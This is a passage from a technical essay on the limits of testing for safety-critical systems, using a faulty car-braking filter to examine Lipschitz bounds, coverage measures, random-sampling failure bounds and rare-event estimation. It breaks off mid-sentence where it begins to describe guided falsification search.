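If every tested margin is greater than L·r, the margin is positive everywhere, so the whole range is safe. Samari and colleagues give a more general form of this rule and note that it leaves no probability of a violation when the system is deterministic and the tests form a grid.

In the braking example, the margin changes fastest at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), where the rate is 0.5 + 22.2/8, so L is about 3.28 metres per m/s. The smallest tested margin is 3.02 metres, also at 80 km/h.

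| Spacing of tests | Number of tests | r | L·r | Below 3.02 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 8 | 1.39 m/s | 4.55 m | no |
| 5 km/h | 15 | 0.69 m/s | 2.28 m | yes |

Tests every 10 km/h are not enough for the rule in this form, but tests every 5 km/h are.

The rule requires more tests than necessary because it applies the smallest margin to every test. A test covers every speed within m(xᵢ)/L of its own, so a test with a larger margin covers more of the range. The test at 70 km/h has a margin of 11.65 metres and covers speeds from about 57 to 83 km/h. A test at 20 km/h has a margin of 40.29 metres and covers everything up to 64 km/h. Together, these two tests prove that the car complies over the whole range. The original eight tests also prove this if the tester uses each test's own margin.

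The Lipschitz rule is useful when an engineer does not know the whole formula for the margin and so cannot calculate it without tests. If the detection distance, reaction time and deceleration do not change with speed, an upper limit on the reaction time and a lower limit on the deceleration are enough to give L. The engineer does not need to know the detection distance, because the tests measure its effect.

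Other partial knowledge can also make a finite set of tests enough. If the engineer knows the form of the formula but none of its three constants (detection distance, reaction time and deceleration), exact measurements at three different speeds determine all three. Samari and colleagues describe a similar result for linear systems, where one sufficiently varied run can be enough to reconstruct the system's behaviour.

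These calculations assume that a second run at the same speed would give the same margin. In the NHTSA research that the makers cited, the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds in tests at 40 km/h or less. At 80 km/h, a car covers 3.3 metres in 0.15 seconds, which is more than the whole margin in the example. A tester would have to subtract the largest possible variation from each measured margin before applying the rule.

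### Why the tests cannot supply the constant

The faulty filter shows what happens when L is wrong. Just below 62 km/h, the car stops with almost 18 metres to spare, but just above that speed it doesn't brake at all. Because the margin jumps at 62 km/h, no finite L is valid. The car still passes all 15 tests, because the fault lies between the tests at 60 and 65 km/h. An engineer who assumed that L was 3.28 would wrongly conclude that the car was safe, even with correct arithmetic.

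A very steep slope is almost as bad as a jump. If the filter took effect gradually over a range of 0.1 km/h, L would be finite but at least 640 metres per m/s. The simple rule would then require more than 2,000 tests to cover speed alone.

Estimating L from the steepest change between neighbouring tests can give a value that is too low. For the 15 tests, the steepest change is between 75 and 80 km/h and gives an estimate of 3.19 metres per m/s, while the true value for the sound car is 3.28. For a smooth margin, the estimate can never be too high, because the average slope between two tests always equals the actual slope at some point between them. The car with the faulty filter has the same 15 results and therefore the same estimate, but its real margin has no finite L.

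Smoothness alone does not rule out a failure between test points. Suppose a third car's margin is lower than the sound car's by 20·sin²(πs/5) metres, where s is the speed in km/h. The reduction is zero at every multiple of 5 km/h, so all 15 tests give the same results as for the sound car. At 77.5 km/h the reduction is 20 metres, and the car hits the obstacle. The margin has no jumps, and its Lipschitz constant is finite, but at about 48 metres per m/s it is far above the 6.38 obtained by doubling the estimate of 3.19 as a precaution.

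Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, make the same argument for systems that involve chance. They construct a system whose probability of reaching a target rises and falls regularly as the starting point changes. For any finite number of samples, they can choose the pattern so that every sampled starting point has a probability of 1 while others have lower probabilities. They compare this with the sampling theorem in signal processing, under which regular measurements determine a signal only if one knows the highest frequency it contains. A known Lipschitz constant plays a similar role by limiting how quickly the probability can change between samples.

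The constant therefore has to come from a source other than the same tests, such as physical limits on the brakes or an analysis of the code. Grover and colleagues call finding it "highly non-trivial" and assume in their method that it is given.

### A missing wall in a simulated world

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines a practical case in which a sampled test and a Lipschitz constant give false reassurance. The study concerns programs that predict how a simulated object will move, which a planner uses to try out possible actions before choosing one. Before anyone relies on such a program, an acceptance test compares its predictions with the true motion on random runs.

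In the simplest experiment, a cart moves along a line with a wall across it. The program leaves out the wall, but its predictions are exact everywhere else. If a random run touches the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For one wall position, r was 1.14 percent, so an acceptance test of 40 runs would miss the wall about 63 percent of the time. The planner using this program steered the cart into the wall in all 20 trials. It earned an average reward of 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner whose program included the wall.

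Language models wrote the programs for the cart and for a similar pendulum. Whenever the set of examples included no collision, the accepted program lacked the barrier. As with the two invented cars, programs with and without the barrier fit such data equally well.

Aguilar Martín also proved that a Lipschitz constant prevents large errors from being confined to very small regions. Suppose the true motion and the program's prediction both have Lipschitz constants of at most L, and they differ by η at some point. Their difference can shrink no faster than 2L, so it must stay above a tolerance ε at every point within (η − ε)/(2L). A large error therefore occupies a region with a minimum size, and random runs have a calculable chance of landing in it.

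Aguilar Martín used this argument to show that, for any L up to 5.77, passing the acceptance test would rule out, at a stated level of confidence, an error as large as the missing wall. But the real wall stops the cart instantly, so the true motion has a jump there and no finite L. The guarantee therefore does not cover the one error in the program. It also applies only to a region that the random runs visited often enough, which contained just 1.9 percent of the points that the misled planner queried. The work is a single-author preprint with experiments on small simulated systems, but the result about the size of errors is a theorem and does not depend on the experiments.

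### How the cost grows with the number of conditions

Even a proven Lipschitz constant becomes hard to use when a standard covers many factors. Testing 15 values of speed takes 15 tests, but testing every combination of 15 values for each of six factors takes 15⁶ = 11,390,625 tests. At ten minutes per test, running them nonstop on one test track would take about 217 years.

That many tests may still be too few, because every factor uses up part of the margin. A test covers the points around it only if its margin exceeds

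L₁r₁ + L₂r₂ + … + L₆r₆,

where each term is the largest change that one factor can cause within its own spacing. Tests every 5 km/h already use 2.28 metres for speed. Even if the smallest tested margin were still 3.02 metres, the other five factors together would have only about 0.75 metres left.

At 1,000 tests per second, a simulator could run the 11,390,625 tests in just over three hours. With twelve factors, it would need about 4,100 years. Samari and colleagues say the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether the points are on a grid or random. They consider these methods suitable mainly for simulators.

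Monotonicity greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If engineers can prove that increasing any of the six factors only ever reduces the margin, one test with all six at their highest values is enough. If they can prove only that the margin either never rises or never falls as one factor increases and the others stay fixed, they need to test the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of extreme values, because the smallest margin must occur at one of them.

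Neither approach is practical for the camera images that many automated vehicles rely on. There is usually no reason to expect that brightening one pixel will always make the task harder or always make it easier. A grid would be far too large, since even an image of 100 pixels with 15 levels of brightness has about 4 × 10¹¹⁷ possible versions.

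## What coverage measures show

A full grid over many conditions soon needs too many tests, so engineers usually run a smaller set and report its coverage, which is the share of some defined list of items that the tests exercise. The items may be lines of code, combinations of settings or types of traffic situation. A figure of 100 percent sounds like a claim about the whole required range, but it supports such a claim only if four premises hold:

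- The list is right, meaning that its items together include every condition in the range.
- The tests exercised every item.
- One test stands for its whole item, so a pass at one point means a pass everywhere in that item.
- The verdict on each test was correct.

Suppose the items A₁, …, A_K make up the required range X, and each test xᵢ lies in Aᵢ. The K passes establish φ(x) for all x in X only if, for each i, φ(xᵢ) implies φ(x) for every x in Aᵢ. The coverage percentage measures the share of items that the tests exercised and gives no evidence for the other three premises.

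Each premise can fail separately. In the simulated world with the missing wall, the list was incomplete, because a list drawn from a program's code can't include code that nobody wrote. A Pentium test that checked only whether the chip returned a number would have given wrong verdicts. A failure between test points can occur even when the list is complete, the coverage is full and the verdicts are accurate, because one item can contain both passing and failing conditions, and its test may have used a passing one. Exact equivalence classes, monotonicity or a known Lipschitz constant can justify letting one test stand for many, but a coverage report normally includes none of them.

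### Structural coverage of code

Structural coverage takes its items from the program itself. Statement coverage counts the lines that the tests execute, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Both would have helped with the faulty filter if its code contained a line such as

if speed > 62 and speed < 63: suppress braking.

The eight tests at multiples of 10 km/h never trigger the suppression, so a coverage report would mark it as unexecuted. An engineer could then add a test at 62.5 km/h, which the car would fail.

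This works because the fault has its own branch. But the car that switches between two braking systems has only the decision "if speed < 60, use the low-speed system; otherwise use the high-speed system". Tests at 50 and 60 km/h execute both branches and still miss the failure just below the changeover. Coverage would help even less with a software version of the Pentium's division method, since almost any division executes the line that reads the table, whichever cell it reads.

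Decisions with several conditions need a finer measure. Suppose a car brakes only when an obstacle is ahead and the gap is closing. One test has an obstacle but no closing gap, and another has a closing gap but no obstacle. Together, the tests make each condition both true and false, but the car never brakes. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that condition coverage therefore does not guarantee branch coverage.

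Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. It requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. The aviation software standard DO-178C asks for it in the most critical software, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Take the rule "brake if (an obstacle is ahead and the gap is closing) or the driver presses the pedal":

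| Test | Obstacle | Closing | Pedal | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in the closing gap, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal. Four tests therefore replace the eight possible combinations. For a decision with ten independent conditions, 11 tests can replace 1,024.

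MC/DC checks how conditions combine but not whether the numbers in them are correct. If "closing" should mean faster than 2 km/h but the programmer wrote 5, tests at 0 and 30 km/h still pass. Kim and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that a stricter coverage measure will find more faults, and that experiments have not settled the question.

### Combinations of settings

Combinatorial coverage measures which combinations of factor values the tests include. The tester lists a few values for each factor, and coverage is complete at strength t when every combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one test. The most common version, pairwise coverage, uses t = 2.

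Covering every pair of input values can take far fewer tests than covering every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each, which allows 10²⁰ settings. It has only 19,000 pairs of values, and each test covers 190 of them. Pairwise coverage therefore takes at least 100 tests, and a practical suite needs a few hundred at most.

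The car that fails only with a nearly empty battery, freezing air and a downhill slope shows the risk. Its eight combinations split into two suites of four:

| Suite | Battery | Air | Slope | Result at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | full | mild | level | stops |
| A | full | freezing | downhill | stops |
| A | nearly empty | mild | downhill | stops |
| A | nearly empty | freezing | level | stops |
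| B | nearly empty | freezing | downhill | hits the obstacle |
| B | nearly empty | mild | level | stops |
| B | full | freezing | level | stops |
| B | full | mild | downhill | stops |

Each suite contains every pair of values, so each has 100 percent pairwise coverage, but only suite B finds the failure. Three-way coverage would require all eight tests.

The value of t needed depends on how many factors real failures involve. NIST, the US standards institute, collected failure data from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and other software. In the web server, a single value triggered roughly 40 percent of the failures and a pair of values another 30 percent. Three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90 percent. NIST's summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, reports a maximum of four to six factors and calls the evidence "certainly not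 conclusive".

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is "in some sense" equivalent to testing everything. As practical support for the rule, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in five trial projects, teams using combinatorial methods found defects that teams choosing tests by hand had missed. They also cite widely varying estimates of the share of software faults that pairwise testing could identify, from 50 to 97 percent.

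The data cover only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that needed eight particular values at once would be rare and hard to explain, so it could easily be missing from them. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, gives the data some independent support by comparing them with 7,685 decisions in avionics software. It reports that the number of factors in a fault follows a similar pattern to the number of variables in a decision, at least for untested software. As testing and use remove the easy faults, however, those that remain tend to involve more factors, so pairwise testing may be least effective on a mature product.

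The interaction rule concerns how many factors are involved in a failure and doesn't determine which values to test, which is a larger problem for a performance standard. The faulty filter depends on speed alone, so it is a one-factor fault, but testing every listed speed still misses it unless the list includes one between 62 and 63 km/h. For continuous inputs, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo assume ten equivalence classes in place of ten values, which presupposes that one test represents its whole class. Kumar's finest grid in the earthquake study had complete combinatorial coverage at every strength but still missed the violation.

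### Bins in an operational design domain

Scenario coverage applies the same idea to an ODD. Testers cut continuous factors such as speed and temperature into bins, and each combination of bins forms a cell. Suppose a standard covers speeds from 50 to 80 km/h and air temperatures from 0 to 30 °C, with bins of 10 km/h and 10 °C. One test at the centre of each cell gives these results:

| Air temperature | 50–60 km/h | 60–70 km/h | 70–80 km/h |
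|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 °C | 55 km/h, 25 °C: pass | 65 km/h, 25 °C: pass | 75 km/h, 25 °C: pass |
| 10–20 °C | 55 km/h, 15 °C: pass | 65 km/h, 15 °C: pass | 75 km/h, 15 °C: pass |
| 0–10 °C | 55 km/h, 5 °C: pass | 65 km/h, 5 °C: pass | 75 km/h, 5 °C: pass |

The tests fill every bin and every pair of bins, so coverage is 100 percent by both measures. Suppose the filter suppresses braking only when the speed is between 62 and 63 km/h and the temperature is below 3 °C. That failure takes up 3 percent of one cell, and the test at 65 km/h and 5 °C misses it. Tests at the corners of the cell would also miss it, because none of them lies between 62 and 63 km/h. Bins of 1 km/h by 3 °C would catch it, but they would require 300 tests instead of nine.

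Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, propose a framework that puts sampled tests and formal proofs on the same scale. They treat the ODD as a space with a volume V, found by multiplying the ranges of its continuous factors and the number of combinations of its discrete ones. A single test is a point and has no volume, so they assign it a box that extends a "tolerable resolution" wᵢ to either side in each dimension. The box has volume

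V₀ = (2w₁)(2w₂)…(2w_N),

and full coverage takes n = V/V₀ tests, rounded up. In the example, V is 30 × 30 = 900. A resolution of 5 km/h and 5 °C gives V₀ = 100, so n = 9, and the nine passing tests count as full coverage of a range that contains a failure. (The formula can also give too few tests when the boxes do not fit the range evenly. A range of 35 by 35 needs 16 such boxes to cover it, but the formula gives 13.)

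The framework takes the resolution from the verification requirement, so whoever writes that requirement decides how much volume each test represents. Zhao and colleagues "optimistically assume" that the industry has agreed on this volume. They add that a tester may use fewer tests given evidence that one test's result determines the results of a group of others.

For formal certification, Zhao and colleagues define a "specification penetration rate" as the share of the claimed volume in which the specification holds under a given controller. One way to estimate it is to use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a vehicle could get into. The analysis can also identify conditions in which no controller could avoid a crash, such as when an obstacle appears too close. A tester who sees only failed runs has to do extra work to confirm that they were unavoidable. The rate may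 be below 100 percent because the model differs from reality, the controller has limits, or the specification is hard to translate into a form that a computer can check. Zhao and colleagues say that calculating the rate is an open problem.

For either method, the coverage ratio is the verified volume divided by the total volume, but equal ratios can provide very different strengths of evidence. A formal result of 90 percent means the specification holds at every point in 90 percent of the modelled range, while a sampled result of 90 percent means the boxes around the passing tests fill 90 percent of that range. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report the method and, for tests, who chose the resolution and on what evidence.

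### A minimum set of scenarios

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose stricter rules for choosing the tests. Their minimum scenario set is the smallest set that meets four constraints:

- **Cells:** every listed cell contains at least a set number of tests.
- **Boundaries:** tests include the edges of each bin and any known point where safety changes abruptly.
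- **Combinations:** every two-way or three-way combination of bins appears for the factors that matter most.
- **Malfunctions:** each way the function can go wrong has its own tests, run under conditions where it would be dangerous.

The boundary constraint would help with the car that changes braking systems at 60 km/h if the tester ran the car both at that speed and just below it. The constraint would reveal the faulty filter only if someone already knew about the limits at 62 and 63 km/h.

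Arab and colleagues also want enough tests per cell to estimate its success rate. Their formula requires 185 independent tests in a cell to get within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 95 percent confidence. That many tests, drawn at random across the cell, would very probably hit a failure region that filled 3 percent of it, but could easily miss a much smaller one.

Their case study did not build such a set. It ran a simulated car towards a truck blocking a T-junction, on a grid of speeds and times to collision. A coarse grid of 25 runs misplaced the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions by up to 0.5 seconds, or about 7 metres at 50 km/h. A finer grid of 1,165 runs located the boundary much more accurately and also found 22 cells in which the car could not avoid the crash but could make it less severe. The coarse grid had one run for every 47 of the finer cells, so it could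 easily have missed all 22.

Arab and colleagues report that the finer grid covers 100 percent of the parameter space, compared with 1 percent or less for traditional methods. They calculate that percentage from their own list of 1,165 cells, so the 25 runs would also count as full coverage if the list had 25 cells.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage gives a tester little information about a neural network, because the program performs much the same arithmetic on every input and its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of the network's small computing units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks, which left room for further tests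 to increase coverage.

Two neurons are enough to reproduce the faulty filter. One outputs max(0, v − 62.5) and the other max(0, 62.5 − v), where v is the speed in km/h, and the car brakes if their sum exceeds 0.5. The sum is the distance of v from 62.5, so the car does not brake from 62 to 63 km/h. Tests at 60 and 70 km/h both pass, and each activates a different neuron, so neuron coverage is 100 percent.

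Researchers soon proposed finer versions, such as k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts the sections the tests reach. For the two-neuron filter over speeds from 10 to 80 km/h, ten sections per neuron can still miss the fault. A hundred sections would force a test inside the faulty band, but reaching them all would take nearly 200 tests, much like a fine grid of speeds. Other researchers adapted MC/DC to networks, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many later measures.

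An early criticism, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), reported that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, occur throughout the finely divided space that these measures define. A pass on an ordinary input is therefore weak evidence about the rest of its section. The paper also argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure by adding a term that rewarded higher coverage to existing attack algorithms. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, and their inputs were less natural.

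*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examines a finding that coverage-driven methods uncover fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradients, which show how its output changes with its input. Retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, so coverage-driven methods may still reveal different defects.

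Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran a cleaner comparison on language models. They made two kinds of altered copies of 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. Harmless changes, such as "How" to "Htow", left the model's answer the same, while adversarial changes, such as "medicine" to "medicwne", made it wrong. Across 33 comparisons, the adversarial copies raised coverage by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. The gap should have been much larger if coverage tracked errors. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but nearly all were small.

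The problem is clearest in BERT, where the correctly classified inputs alone covered 100 percent of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25, so adding 5,000 errors could not change the figure. The measures were better at tracking variety. They responded as expected to a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 cases and to a wider mix of categories in 30 of 33. The main models in the study, BERT, T5 and Llama 2, are several years old, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

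Some newer measures are unreliable even as counts. Kim and colleagues examined NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure based on how much neuron outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so running more tests can reduce the measured coverage. NLC's designers proposed counting a test only when it raises the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the highest and lowest totals differed by up to 10.42 percent.

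They also checked whether a supposedly weaker test set found fewer faults. They made 101 faulty versions of a network by introducing mistakes that developers typically make. The original test images detected 44 of the faulty versions, and slightly altered images that had not changed the original network's answers detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

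### What nobody has tested

The strongest argument for coverage measures is that they show what has not been tested. A finding that no test exercised an item is true whether or not one test can represent the whole item. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* argues that untested combinations of settings mark a part of the input space where the software has not yet been shown to work, and that their share helps to estimate the remaining risk. In the battery example, suite A has full pairwise coverage but only 50 percent three-way coverage, and a list of its four missing three-way combinations would include the one that makes the car crash.

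The same check works on a standard. If an engineer divided the speeds at which FMVSS No. 127 requires automatic braking into bins and marked each bin that the track tests reach, no bin above 100 km/h would be marked.

Under DO-178C, aviation engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage to find code that those tests never exercised. They have to account for each gap, which may come from a missing test, an incomplete requirement or code that should not be there. The faulty filter's instruction to suppress braking would stand out as code that no requirement calls for.

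## What random sampling and guided search show

Random sampling does not need the list of items that a coverage figure depends on. The tester draws the conditions for each test from a chosen distribution, such as one that makes every speed from 10 to 80 km/h equally likely, and then uses probability theory to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. In a guided search, an algorithm uses earlier results to choose each test. Guided search often finds failures sooner, but the tests that the system passes do not support the same kind of bound.

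### What N random passes establish

Let p be the probability that the system fails at a condition drawn at random. If the draws are independent, the chance that all N tests pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

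Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 passes and no failures, for example, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 1 percent. The confidence refers to the procedure. A system with a higher p would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests.

The faulty filter suppresses braking over 1 km/h of a 70 km/h range, so a random test finds the fault with probability p = 1/70 if all speeds are equally likely. The chance that N random tests all miss it is (69/70)ᴺ, which first drops below 5 percent at N = 209. Eight random tests would find it about 11 percent of the time.

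When only speed varies, the earlier grid is certain to find the band and needs 141 tests, fewer than random sampling. But the grid grew to 17,625 tests once temperature, slope and battery charge also varied, while random sampling would still need only 209. This is because the chance of a hit depends on the share of possible tests that fail, not on how many conditions vary. Varying more conditions increases the number of random tests needed only if it makes that share smaller. If the filter also required air below 3 °C, in a range from 0 to 40 °C, the tester would need 2,795 random tests.

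The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. A commuter who sets the cruise control to 62.5 km/h would meet the fault far more often than 1 time in 70. A low p also does not guarantee compliance with a standard that covers every speed in the range. If the faulty band were only 0.01 km/h wide, the car would violate the standard but have a 97 percent chance of passing all 209 random tests.

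### Very low failure rates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the limit that aviation engineers use for a safety-critical function such as flight control, which is a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft and 342 years for a thousand flying nonstop.

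Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether the problem could be avoided by having separate teams write several versions of a program, with a vote among the versions deciding each output. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives a very small number, but the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. They argued that demonstrating independence at such low failure rates is as infeasible as demonstrating the failure rate itself.

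In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a stated prior belief and update it with evidence. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is then

t/(t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of lasting another year. Raising its chance of surviving the next hour to 1 − 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion hours of testing.

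Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a similar claim about them would take only 3.9 million miles.

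### A test for unjustified braking

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten such tests. It begins with an example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing in a vehicle has broken. In the example, an AEB system brakes a car without reason, and the car behind may run into it. The example allows these collisions to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

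If A is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the accepted chance of passing a system exactly at that limit, the car must drive

τ = −ln(α)/A

kilometres without an unjustified braking event. For α = 0.05, this is the rule of three with kilometres in place of tests.

Suppose drivers average 1 million km between rear-end collisions. The test then takes 3.0 million km at 95 percent confidence. ISO 21448 uses 67 percent in its example, which cuts the distance to 1.1 million km but lets a system exactly at the limit pass a third of the time. Raising the confidence from 67 to 99 percent multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would be right for a starting point of 63 percent.)

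The tester must also choose the distance in advance. Suppose a maker plans to drive 3.0 million km, records one unjustified braking event, and extends the test to 4.74 million km, the distance required by a plan that allows one event. A system exactly at the limit now has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent, because it can pass at either distance.

The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. Either assumption can fail on real roads. If a steel bridge triggers false braking whenever a car passes, ten cars on that route provide little more evidence than one, and a route without such a bridge provides none about the fault. The test therefore has to include the roads, weather and traffic that customers will meet, in realistic proportions.

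### Prior evidence, harder tests and separate parts

One reply to the infeasibility argument is that engineers rarely start with no knowledge of a system. In a simple Bayesian model, 1 million km without a failure on an equivalent earlier system shortens the new system's test by 1 million km. But equivalence is hard to show, because even a small software change can greatly alter behaviour. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning experience with an earlier system into a prior.

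The choice of prior can also shorten a test without any new evidence. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives the same 3.0 million km as before. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and reduces the test distance to 1.92 million km. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

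Testers can also run rare, difficult conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If darkness accounts for 1 percent of driving but half of the test runs, each failure in darkness counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The method saves effort only if the tester oversamples conditions that cause failures. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that applied it to road testing, and warned against choosing routes because of a chance correlation with failures. They saw less risk in leaving out conditions under which the system is certain to be inactive.

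Testing a system's parts separately can reduce the number of tests much more. Suppose a car misses an obstacle only if both its camera and its radar miss it, and the target is at most one miss in 100 million obstacles. Testing the whole system would require 300 million obstacles. If the sensors fail independently, testers need only show that each misses at most 1 in 10,000. That takes about 37,000 tests of each sensor at 97.5 percent confidence, which gives at least 95 percent confidence in the two claims together.

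But suppose a rare kind of fog blinds both sensors at 1 obstacle in 100,000. The system then misses obstacles at least 1,000 times as often as the target allows. The 37,000 tests of either sensor would probably include no such fog, so both sensors could pass. Tests of each sensor alone cannot show that the sensors share no cause of failure, so testers need evidence of this from the design.

Near misses are also useful evidence because they are much more common than crashes. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest calls in ordinary driving and extends it to estimate how often crashes will occur. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which this method needed much less driving than the zero-failure test and gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics. The estimates depended heavily on how researchers measured near misses. None of the approaches in the review could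 fully replace driving on real roads.

Researchers have applied a similar idea to language models, where a harmful answer too rare to appear in a few thousand test queries may appear once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each query, then used the highest probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest in a larger one. They compared these forecasts with measurements on up to 1,000 times as many queries. In the misuse tests, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, which may stop being true when users discover a new way of phrasing harmful requests.

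### A risk budget for a braking network

Levy and Perl propose that regulators use statistical tests to decide whether an AI system is safe enough. An authority first publishes an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances that the system must handle. The developer then estimates an upper limit on the failure probability by sampling, without access to the system's internal workings. Levy and Perl call a passing result a certificate, although it bounds the probability of failure and does not rule failures out.

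Their example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians for an AEB system. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The total must satisfy

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ,

where Pᵢ is the probability of failure under a disturbance and ωᵢ is its exposure weight, the estimated frequency with which the car meets that disturbance.

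Suppose glare is present 5 percent of the time, scratches 1 percent, and noise always. Weighted by these frequencies, failure probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁹, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would add up to exactly the 10⁻⁹ limit. If glare turned out to be three times as common, the total would rise to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, even though the network had not changed. The frequencies therefore need as much evidence as the failure probabilities. The sum also leaves out combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens, unless someone gives them their own terms.

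To estimate each probability, the developer draws images in which the network has correctly recognised a pedestrian, adds random disturbances to each image, and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. A bell curve fitted to these scores gives the probability that a wrong answer will cross a set threshold. The developer averages the results over all the images and adds a safety allowance based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

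Starting only with images that the network gets right leaves out any pedestrian it misses without a disturbance. The unit of risk is also unclear, because δ is a rate per hour but the tests measure a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each had a 10⁻⁹ chance of error, about 1 hour in 10,000 would contain an error. An error in one image would not necessarily stop the car from braking, but errors in neighbouring images are unlikely to be independent. Converting between the probability per image and the rate per hour would require a model of how errors persist and when they matter.

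The safety allowance creates an even larger problem. For an allowance of t, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1/α)/(2t²)

images. To support a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every estimated failure probability were zero. Processing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and point out that developers can calculate n in advance, but they do not give the number. Their case study reports no measurements.

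Using a bell curve avoids having to observe rare failures directly, but it assumes that they follow the same pattern as common results. Levy and Perl warn that random samples may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and so make an unsafe system appear safe. They cite a check on language models with random typing errors, in which the method estimated 94.44 percent robustness when the true figure was 94.61 percent. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

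Separating the two decisions, as the proposal does, is useful even if the target can't be met. A regulator that publishes δ has to say how much risk it accepts, and anyone can repeat the test against the same figure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be much easier to support by sampling than one of 1 in a billion.

### How a guided search works

Falsification is a search for a counterexample that uses the margin from each run. An optimiser, an algorithm that looks for the lowest value of a quantity, works as follows:

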